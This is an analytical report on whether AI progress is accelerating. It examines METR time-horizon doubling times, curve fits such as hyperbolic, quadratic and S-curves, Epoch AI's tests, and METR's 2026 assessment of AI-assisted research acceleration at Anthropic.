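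### When a tenfold gain is easy

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve f that can only rise:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

The curve converts human time into difficulty for AI, and all the models share it. A fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, which can differ from what its length predicts, and allows for correlation between repeated attempts at a task. A model's runs on a task all agreed 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent expected if attempts were independent, so repeated runs provide less information than the same number of independent runs would.

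The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, where tasks that take humans longer are hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's plot.

Nguyen and Fithian checked the curve by predicting results on task families they had left out of the fitting. Both versions did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. The advantage came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was within the margin of error.

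A flat stretch in f can make the horizon accelerate temporarily. Suppose ability rises at a steady rate that normally doubles the horizon every six months, but f rises only a quarter as fast as usual between 2 and 30 minutes. The horizon would go through the 3.9 doublings in that range in about 6 months instead of 23. Progress would seem to speed up sharply and then slow down, even though ability grew steadily.

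METR's published horizons mostly avoid this effect, because a straight line cannot follow the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian found that the rescaled ability scores from their fuller model are almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). A bend in METR's plot is therefore best read as a bend in ability on a log-odds scale, and the hours on the axis are a less literal measure of task length than they appear to be.

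Inverting the formula to get log₂ h = f⁻¹(α/β) also clarifies the debate about much longer tasks. If f flattens as tasks get longer, a steady rise in α makes log₂ h curve upward, which is super-exponential growth. If f levels off completely, ability passes the highest difficulty at some date and the horizon becomes infinite, even though ability stays finite. Lifland and Jurkovic argue that doublings become easier as tasks get longer, which amounts to claiming that f flattens. METR's tasks go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that f stays nearly straight beyond that length. It could become flatter or steeper.

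### An index of research records

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, avoided the ceiling by continually adding new benchmarks, much as a stock index adds companies. They used results from the website Papers With Code on 8,858 combinations of task and dataset. When a model set a record, they calculated its proportional improvement over the previous best. They averaged each day's improvements, giving more weight to benchmarks with more entries, and multiplied the average by the ratio of records set to benchmarks that had appeared in the past year. They then compounded the daily results to produce the index.

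The index grew at a roughly constant exponential rate, doubling about every 2.5 to 3 years, while AI papers and patents doubled every ten years over a longer period. Douglas and Verstyuk report that the index has grown faster recently and suggest that computing resources devoted to AI may have grown faster than their model assumes. With only 14 yearly observations, it is hard to distinguish a constant rate from a moderate acceleration.

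How the index is constructed also affects its growth rate. Raising accuracy from 90 to 95 percent counts as a 5.6 percent improvement, but if the benchmark reports error rates, the same result counts as a 50 percent improvement, because the error rate falls from 10 to 5 percent. The number of records also depends on how many researchers submit results, so the index partly measures activity in the field. Its doubling time is therefore not comparable with that of METR's horizons, which is measured in months.

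### Whether capability has a natural scale

Some critics argue that no scale of general capability is natural. Differences and ratios in temperature and length have physical meaning, but AI researchers can observe only that one model solves more problems than another. A Stanford AIMS Lab text on measurement warns that numbers make it easy to say that one model is twice as able as another, or that two gaps in ability are equal. Such statements are justified only if those relations hold between the models themselves.

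Item response theory doesn't settle the choice of scale, because its ability scores, like Elo ratings, can be read as logarithms of strength. Ability θ and strength exp(θ) predict the same benchmark results, so those results can't determine which is the real measure of capability. ECI uses θ, and Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but notes that other quantities need not be linear in ECI. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon, so the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to about a 16-fold increase in task length.

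ECI and time horizons therefore show much the same progress on different scales. Ho and colleagues found that their ability score explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The two measures now agree partly because Epoch AI includes METR's time horizons among the 59 benchmarks in ECI.

Treating the horizon as a direct measure of capability also gives odd results when applied to people. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 75 percent of METR's tasks and o3 about 66 percent, yet Opus 4.5 had roughly three times the horizon. If two job applicants had similar scores, few employers would conclude that one was three times as good a programmer as the other.

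The choice of scale affects gradual acceleration more than sudden changes of pace. Let z = φ(y) be a new scale, where φ is smooth and increasing. Then

z′ = φ′(y) · y′

z″ = φ′(y) · y″ + φ″(y) · (y′)²

A suitable φ can make the second line zero for any smoothly rising curve, so a change of scale can always turn gradual acceleration into a straight line. But if the slope of y doubles abruptly at some date, φ′(y) is the same just before and just after it, so the slope of z doubles too. This doesn't hold if the scale has a break of its own. For example, if a test joins two sets of tasks with different discrimination and a researcher treats them as alike, steady progress will appear to change pace at the join.

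The best reply to the objection is that human time has a practical meaning whether or not it measures intelligence. An hour of work has a price, two hours are twice as long as one, and anyone planning to hand a project to AI needs to know how long a project it can complete. Even *How to game the METR plot* calls task length a better guide to automation than accuracy. Super-exponential growth in the horizon would matter to someone asking when AI will finish month-long software projects, even if the same progress were linear in ECI.

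This meaning holds only for work that resembles the tasks. METR describes its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours, and a professional who knew the project might need much less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic grading, and METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In some fields, human time may not be a useful scale. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time correlated only weakly with AI success on video-understanding tasks.

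## Growth in the length of tasks that AI completes

The main evidence for super-exponential AI progress comes from METR's time horizons. METR plots the logarithms of these horizons against the models' release dates and fits a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the growth in the plot comes from the data.

### METR's estimates since 2025

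METR's 2025 paper found that AI models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also argues against a logistic S-curve, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and because, when only the early part of an S-curve is visible, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

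Later estimates of the doubling time have been shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He judged that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50 percent faster than before. He had thought an eight-hour time horizon possible by August 2025 if progress was very fast, but GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

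In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, used the new results to calculate that time horizons were growing tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year (doubling every 7.6 months) before 2024. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, analyzed the same release with a different statistical model and got a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95 percent interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

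The essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable part of spending on compute. Growth had neither slowed nor sped up by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update. The doubling time was 3.6 months, the same as the essay's figure from early that year.

The November update covers harder work than METR's earlier estimates. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, and that models had nearly saturated even the enlarged set by early 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did poorly on some tasks that require judgment. METR staff found none of the AI-designed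 evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend may therefore not carry over to work whose results are hard to check.

### Why the estimated doubling time fell

The fall in doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 months could come from new tasks, a change in the period covered, or faster improvement in the models.

METR's new tasks explain only a small part of the faster growth. Greenblatt's figures already showed a faster pace in 2025, before METR changed the tasks. After the change, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and the new estimates were generally within the old confidence intervals. Some changed a lot, however, such as the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which fell from nine minutes to four. If the best models of November 2026 have a horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, the doubling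 time since November 2023 is 4.5 months starting from nine minutes and 4.0 months starting from four.

The doubling time depends on the starting date. METR estimates a time horizon of four minutes for both GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, so the longest horizon hardly grew in that year. The doubling time up to November 2026 is 4.8 months when measured from March 2023 and 3.5 months when measured from March 2024.

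The next table gives the doubling time implied by each pair of successive models. The horizons come from different versions of METR's tasks. The newest models' release dates vary, so the last row uses the date of the November update.

| From | To | Horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 seconds to 4 minutes | 7.1 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 4 minutes to 4 minutes | No growth |
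| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 4 to 59 minutes | 3.0 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 59 minutes to 2.3 hours | 4.5 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.3 to 4.8 hours | 3.3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4.8 to 12 hours | 1.9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | METR's update, November 2026 | 12 to about 40 hours | Up to 5.5 months |

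The length of tasks that AI completes has clearly grown faster since March 2024 than it did before March 2023, but its doubling time has not kept shrinking since then. The doubling time averaged 3.4 months from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 and 3.7 months from GPT-5 to the November update. If each doubling since March 2024 had taken 10 percent less time than the last, starting from four months, the ninth would have taken about 1.7 months.

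This comparison could easily miss a fall in the doubling time from 3.4 months to 2.5 between the two halves if each horizon has an error of 0.4 in natural logs. Single rows of the table are even less reliable. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* cites a 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Depending on where the true value lies in that range, the doubling time over the following year could be from 2.7 to 12 months.

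The newest horizons have the largest errors, and they strongly influence whether the trend bends. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and explains that there are few long tasks and that their human completion times are more often guessed. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the penalty that keeps fitted constants from taking extreme values. According to METR (2026), the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but affected earlier ones less. Overstating recent horizons more than earlier ones bends the trend upward. In a series of 20 evenly spaced models, each with an independent error of 0.4 in natural logs, overstating the last horizon by 25 percent would raise the estimated curvature by about a quarter of a standard error.

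### The record of the AI 2027 curve

The AI 2027 scenario charted horizons at 80 percent reliability on a super-exponential curve. Its forecast for the end of 2025 soon looked too high. In August, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes at 80 percent reliability, up from 20 minutes for the previous best models. A commenter read the AI 2027 curve as predicting about four hours by the end of the year and doubted that any model would get there in time.

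| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | About 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | About 1 hour |

Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 80 percent reliability was about a sixth of the four hours forecast for December. That is 2.5 doublings short, or about ten months behind at a doubling time of four months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, still reached only about a quarter of the December forecast. The forecast looks accurate only when compared with Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 50 percent reliability, which is a much easier standard.

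The 80 percent horizons are less certain than the 50 percent ones. METR fits two constants to each model's results, which is too few to estimate the top and bottom of the success curve separately (METR, 2026). A model that gets better at hard tasks can therefore have a shorter 80 percent horizon.

Moss argued that METR's 80 percent horizons were roughly ten times too long. Tasks that take people the same time vary a lot in difficulty for AI, and at high reliability the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For the newest AI model in the data he first analyzed, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, he estimated an 80 percent horizon of about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task and 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length. METR's figure was 42 minutes.

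A METR researcher replied that METR's method already includes all tasks of a given length, hard and easy, and Moss accepted that he had misdescribed it. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's. None of these estimates is close to the four hours on the AI 2027 curve.

The scenario's next test is in 2027, when its curve reaches tasks that take people years. A working year is 50 times as long as a working week, so the 50 percent horizon would need 5.6 more doublings to grow from about one working week in November 2026 to one working year. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach that length around July 2028. The 80 percent horizon would take longer, because recent models' 50 percent horizons have been 5 to 14 times as long as their 80 percent horizons. To reach one working year by the end of 2027, the 80 percent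 horizon would have to double about every month and a half.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded many of the scenario's predictions, not just the time-horizon curve, and their result was more favorable. They estimated that overall progress had run at 65 to 75 percent of the forecast pace.

### Hyperbolic fits

After METR published GPT-5's results, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong fitted a family of curves with singularities to the time horizons:

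H(t) = C / (t_S − t)^q

Here t_S is the date at which the horizon H becomes infinite, and q controls how sharply it rises. The contributor took the formula from physics, where some quantities diverge this way near a phase transition, and argued that q should be small because such exponents are usually close to 1. With q = 1 the curve is a hyperbola, and its mean squared error was a third of the exponential's. The fitted values of t_S were November 6, 2025 for q = 1, May 6, 2026 for q = 2 and November 15, 2026 for q = 3.

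The comparison was biased against the exponential. The contributor fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the horizons. On that scale, an error of 10 percent for GPT-5 counts as 14 minutes, while an error of a factor of three for GPT-4 counts as only 8 minutes. Fitting to logarithms gives the factor of three much more weight, so the exponential fits the newest models less closely and scores worse on the ordinary scale.

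Another reader refitted the exponential by the same method as the hyperbolas and got a total error of 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the curve with q = 2. The original contributor added a correction to the post and wrote that the idea had no experimental confirmation so far.

A second warning sign in the original fits was that the error kept falling as q increased, until q reached 40. Under this formula, each doubling takes 2^(−1/q) times as long as the one before, which is 50 percent less time for q = 1, 21 percent less for q = 3, and only 1.7 percent less for q = 40. The curve approaches an ordinary exponential as q grows, so even in the flawed comparison the best fits were close to exponential.

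METR's November 2026 update came five days after the singularity date for q = 3. It provides an out-of-sample test of all these curves.

| Curve | 50% horizon implied for November 20, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exponential from Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 7 months | 16 hours |
| The reader's refitted exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | 24 hours |
| Exponential from Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 4.3 months | 33 hours |
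| Hyperbolic curves with q = 1, 2 and 3 | Infinite |
| METR's estimate | About 40 hours |

The three exponentials all gave values that were too low, the refitted one by a factor of about 1.7. This is some evidence of faster growth after August 2025, but the error is well within the uncertainty for a single recent model. A constant doubling time of 3.6 to 3.9 months would also explain the error.

Cotra's forecast was also too low. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because recent growth might be faster. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

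### Horizons relative to human reliability

A fixed success rate may be the wrong standard for long tasks, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. An alternative is the human-relative horizon, the task length at which an AI's success rate equals that of METR's human testers. By one estimate, this horizon has been doubling every 1.9 months.

The choice of standard can produce this speed without any extra growth in ability. Let x be the base-2 logarithm of task length. If the log-odds of success are α − βx for an AI and a − bx for people, the two are equal at

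x = (α − a) / (β − b)

METR's 50 percent horizon is at x = α/β, where x is the log of task length. Each one-unit rise in the AI's ability α raises METR's log horizon by 1/β and the human-relative log horizon by 1/(β − b), which is larger. If people's success falls with task length 73 percent as steeply as the AI's does (b = 0.73β), a doubling time of seven months on METR's measure becomes 1.9 months on the human-relative one, so growth is faster but still exponential.

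Growth in the horizon becomes super-exponential if newer models lose reliability more slowly as tasks get longer, so that β falls toward b. As the two lines become parallel, their crossing point moves to infinity, which matches the AI Futures Project's argument that horizons must become infinite if AI is to outperform people at every task length. The measure also becomes very unstable, because a tiny change in either slope moves the crossing point a long way when the lines are nearly parallel. The formula can then give absurd values, such as the one in the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is about 840,000 years.

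In an exchange on that page, the person who proposed the measure concedes that the horizons are quite sensitive to the human results and that METR needs better human data. A stronger set of human testers would move the forecast date of human-level horizons from early to late 2026. The proposer defends the trend partly with the Akaike information criterion, which can help choose between curves fitted to the same horizons but can't show whether the human-relative horizon is a better measure than METR's. The November update doesn't settle the forecast either, because an AI's 50 percent horizon doesn't show how often people succeed at tasks of the same length.

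### Four curves that fit equally well

Moss tested the shape of the trend without first reducing each model to a single horizon. He used item response theory. Each task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of its human time plus a random amount of its own, and ability follows a smooth curve over time. He tried four curves:

- a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon
- a quadratic, which means super-exponential growth
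- a power law, which allows growth faster or slower than exponential
- an S-curve with a ceiling

He compared the curves by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. The scores differed by at most about six points, which he considered too little to choose between the curves, and the predicted success rates were almost equally accurate. The estimated power law grew faster than an exponential and gave no support to slower growth. He also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, but his estimate of its date hardly moved from the range he had assumed beforehand, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

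The curves' forecasts differ widely. The next table shows when each curve reaches a 50 percent horizon of one month and of 125 years. The dates imply that a month here means about 730 hours of clock time, which is more than four working months. The table omits the S-curve because it almost never reaches either length.

| Curve | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
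| Exponential | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |

The exponential and quadratic curves predict dates 10 months apart for AI completing one-month tasks, and 31 months apart for 125-year tasks. Moss concludes that a forecaster's prior beliefs determine which curve to use. He considers the quadratic somewhat arbitrary, since he chose it as the simplest super-exponential function.

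These results come from Time Horizon 1.1, which leaves out the oldest models. A METR researcher objected that the other curves would fit the earlier trend badly, and guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit best over the whole period since 2019. Moss then refitted the curves to all the data. The scores differed by only about three points, although the older models added a kink that a single smooth curve fit poorly. He did not test a curve with a break.

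Requiring 80 percent reliability delays the dates but does not make the curves easier to distinguish. Under Moss's stricter definition, which averages over easy and hard tasks, the exponential curve reaches one-month tasks at 80 percent reliability in October 2030, and the quadratic curve reaches them in January 2029.

### Errors in the human times

Moss warned that his intervals were too narrow because he had treated the human times as exact, although many are not. According to the statistician who commented on his analysis, people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the times for the rest were estimates. The statistician had heard that, for tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60 percent of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured average.

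ErnestScribbler's robustness check changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent but changed the time horizons much more. Counting failed human attempts as well as successes raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because METR's method ignores people who ran out of time or gave up. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent.

An uneven correction like this one has little effect on the trend. If the correction for failed attempts raised the oldest model's horizon by 28 percent and the newest one's by 47 percent, it would add only 0.2 doublings to the whole series. Horizons have doubled more than nine times since GPT-4, so the doubling time would change by about 2 percent. An error has to grow with task length over many doublings to change the slope much.

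This makes the fall in the doubling time from seven months to under four hard to attribute to inaccurate human times. It is weaker evidence about curvature, because a 10 percent change in the doubling time is as large as the difference between successive doublings under the AI 2027 rule. The remaining possible bias is that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

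### Horizons on real work

All the fits so far use tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Naam argues that the trend looks very different on the work that AI companies do. He compares benchmark-based horizons at 80 percent reliability with figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 on how well their models complete internal company tasks.

| Benchmark-based figure | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
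|---|---|---|
| Horizon extrapolated from ECI scores, same models | 33 | 41 |
| AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Best horizon extrapolated from ECI scores, September 1, 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The extrapolations convert a model's ECI score into a METR-style horizon. The September figure was 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Neither company may have tested the best model at that date, so the last row is a less fair comparison than the one for the same models.

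The 26.7-hour figure also looks high compared with METR's own results. In November the 50 percent horizon was about 40 hours, and recent models' 50 percent horizons have been 5 to 14 times as long as their 80 percent ones. An 80 percent horizon of roughly 3 to 7 hours would fit that pattern, and would still be about 15 to 35 times as long as OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Naam responds to the objections that ECI may be a poor measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some internal tasks may be impossible. He calls on Anthropic to publish comparable data, which would help settle whether it is ahead.

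Impossible tasks could account for much of the gap in level. Suppose the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, and a fixed share of tasks is impossible, for example because the instructions omit something essential. To succeed on 80 percent of all tasks, the model then has to succeed on more than 80 percent of the possible ones. If 10 percent of tasks are impossible, the 80 percent horizon is half as long as it would be if none were. At 15 percent it is a quarter as long, at 18 percent a tenth, and at 20 percent the model has no 80 percent horizon at all. Benchmark designers remove impossible tasks when they find them, but a company's staff may not know in advance which of their requests are impossible.

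A constant share of such tasks would shorten the horizon without changing its doubling time. Naam's second claim, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend, therefore matters more for the debate over acceleration. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon should roughly double in that period. A change that small is hard to detect in one company's data, especially at 80 percent reliability, where a few failures can shift the estimate. The mix of work may also have changed, because staff tend to give better models harder tasks.

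METR reports that time horizons in several domains outside its main tasks also grew exponentially, although their lengths varied widely. This gives some reason to expect that horizons in other kinds of work will differ in length but grow similarly. But the tasks METR studied in these domains were still mostly benchmarks, and four months of internal data is too little to show whether everyday work follows the same trend more slowly or with a delay.

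## One change of pace or continuing acceleration

Time horizons doubled about every seven months up to early 2023 and about every three and a half months from March 2024 on. The growth rate may have stepped up once and stayed at its new level, or it may have been rising all along and still be rising. Comparing the two doubling times can't distinguish these cases, because both produce the same drop.

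A researcher can distinguish a single change of pace from continuing acceleration only by looking for a bend in the trend within the recent period, and there is little data for this. Suppose 15 record-setting models cover the 26 months from September 2024 to November 2026, with an average doubling time of 3.6 months and an independent error of 0.4 in natural logs on each horizon. For a test of curvature to reach the usual significance threshold, the doubling time would have to shrink from about 8 months to 2.3 within those 26 months. The test could not distinguish a gentler acceleration from a straight line on a log scale. Much of the debate is therefore about why progress sped up, since some causes would speed it up only once and others would keep doing so.

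### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability. It used scales on which steady progress forms a straight line, taking the natural logarithm of METR's time horizons and using ability scores from item response theory for the rest.

| Measure | What it draws on | Forecasts start | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Dozens of benchmarks, with data back to March 2022 | June 2024 | Yes |
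| METR's 50% time horizon | Software tasks from Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2024 | Yes |
| Mathematics index | School-competition to research-level problems, including FrontierMath | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code | January 2025 | No |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another allowed a single break wherever the data best supported it. A third, the "reasoning split", used one straight line for reasoning models and another for all other models. The other five (log-augmented, quadratic, power law, exponential and hyperbolic) accelerate smoothly. Epoch AI scored the curves by how well they predicted results up to six months ahead.

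Across the three measures that accelerated, separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their line was roughly two to three times as steep. Applied to METR's horizons, that difference in slope would shorten a doubling time of 7.6 months to between 2.5 and 3.8 months. The horizon's doubling time was still 3.6 months when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's November update, seven months after Epoch AI's study, as expected from a single change of pace.

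The evidence for a single change is weaker than this result suggests. On each measure, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate. Epoch AI also separated reasoning from non-reasoning models in 2026, when the jump was already visible, and a forecaster in early 2024 could not have known to do this. Out-of-sample tests help detect curves that fit noise, but they don't correct for choosing a curve with hindsight. None of the study's eight candidates was an S-curve, and Epoch AI allowed the five smooth curves to bend only upward.

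Over the same few months as the split, developers began using more compute to run each model, relied more on reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. Any of these could have caused the change in pace, and Epoch AI doesn't try to separate their effects.

The WeirdML result may mean that the speed-up is limited to some kinds of task. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not targeted in recent training. ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed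 a break.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If the growth rate is still rising, there should be signs of another speed-up after 2024. The best evidence for one comes from inside a single company, Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff studied whether AI was accelerating research there. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

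METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

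METR's baseline period already includes the first year of reasoning models. If Epoch AI and METR are both right, growth in ability scores has therefore sped up twice in about two years, which is evidence against a single change of pace.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two explanations for the gap, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested that Anthropic was behind on ECI and that an earlier jump in its scores might have been the company catching up. A company that is catching up improves faster than the frontier for a while, even if the frontier's pace doesn't change.

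METR's time horizons show no second speed-up. The doubling time averaged 3.4 months before August 2025 and 3.7 months after it. Errors in the horizons could hide a 1.4-fold acceleration, which would have cut the doubling time to about 2.4 months. A 1.9-fold acceleration would have cut it to 1.8 months, and models would by now complete tasks far longer than a working week. However, the horizons in the November update come from public models, while the AECI estimate also includes models that Anthropic has not released.

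Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Such a jump can look like faster growth. If scores jump by seven months' worth of ordinary progress in the middle of a year, a straight line fitted to that year is about 1.9 times as steep as the old trend, even though the pace is the same before and after the jump. According to Mowshowitz, the internal models rule out this explanation. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. Both figures are well inside the confidence interval, so the increase is not itself a sign of further acceleration.

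METR also lists reasons why its estimate could be too high. Anthropic's historical rate may have been unusually slow, its models may have overfitted to the benchmarks, and many of the benchmarks are close to saturation. As benchmarks saturate, the index depends more on a few new, hard tests, and an error in those tests' estimated discrimination could change the index's slope.

### What METR credits to AI

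METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but it calls this guess substantially uncertain and says it lacks decisive evidence. It thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

Readers cannot check the reasoning behind the 80 percent. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative," saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure what to make of it. The published case is therefore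 mostly the AECI trend, which can show that progress sped up but not why.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but researchers also use compute to run experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test their extra ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

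speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labor and experiment compute both rise by the same factor, labor supplies 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent. This is inferred from Anthropic's incentives, and public figures don't show how much compute its experiments used. If Tadepalli is right, part of the acceleration will last only as long as Anthropic can keep increasing its experiment compute this quickly.

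In an online comment, Popst points out that ECI accelerated in 2024, at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. AI assistance therefore can't explain this first speed-up, though it may have contributed to the later one.

### The argument from AI-assisted research

The main argument for continuing acceleration is that AI has begun to improve itself through the people and programs that develop it. It has four premises:

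- AI increases the amount of research that an AI company gets done.
- More research finds better algorithms faster.
- Better algorithms produce AI that increases research output further.
- These gains outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

The evidence for the first premise is now strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In a July research note, METR (2026) estimated what an eightfold increase in Anthropic's code output implies for researchers' overall output. If programming took half of a researcher's time before AI, and code and other work combine in the standard Cobb–Douglas formula, output is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. METR found a more than twofold increase under every model it tried, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and not counting any help AI gives with other work.

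Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, from METR's estimate of overall progress to the help that researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The first step uses effective compute, the product of training compute T and algorithmic efficiency A, whose growth rate is g(A) + g(T). If overall growth doubles while compute grows as before, algorithms have to supply the whole increase, so their growth must speed up by a factor of

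2 + g(T)/g(A)

Cotra puts this at about 2.5 to 3. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, it would be 3.4. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate and AI's share of it.

If labor and experiment compute matter equally, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, research speed grows only with the square root of labor. A 2- to 3-fold speed-up then takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because several months of faster progress have already used up the easier ideas. This would be like having each researcher work ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

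Some Anthropic employees gave estimates as high as 12 times in informal polls, but METR gave these little weight because the staff had not thought about them long. Applying Cotra's steps forward to the July figure, a 2.8-fold increase in labor, gives algorithms that improve 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, near the bottom of METR's range. The July figure covers only programming and comes from earlier in the year, so the two estimates don't contradict each other, but they show that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on the assumed formula.

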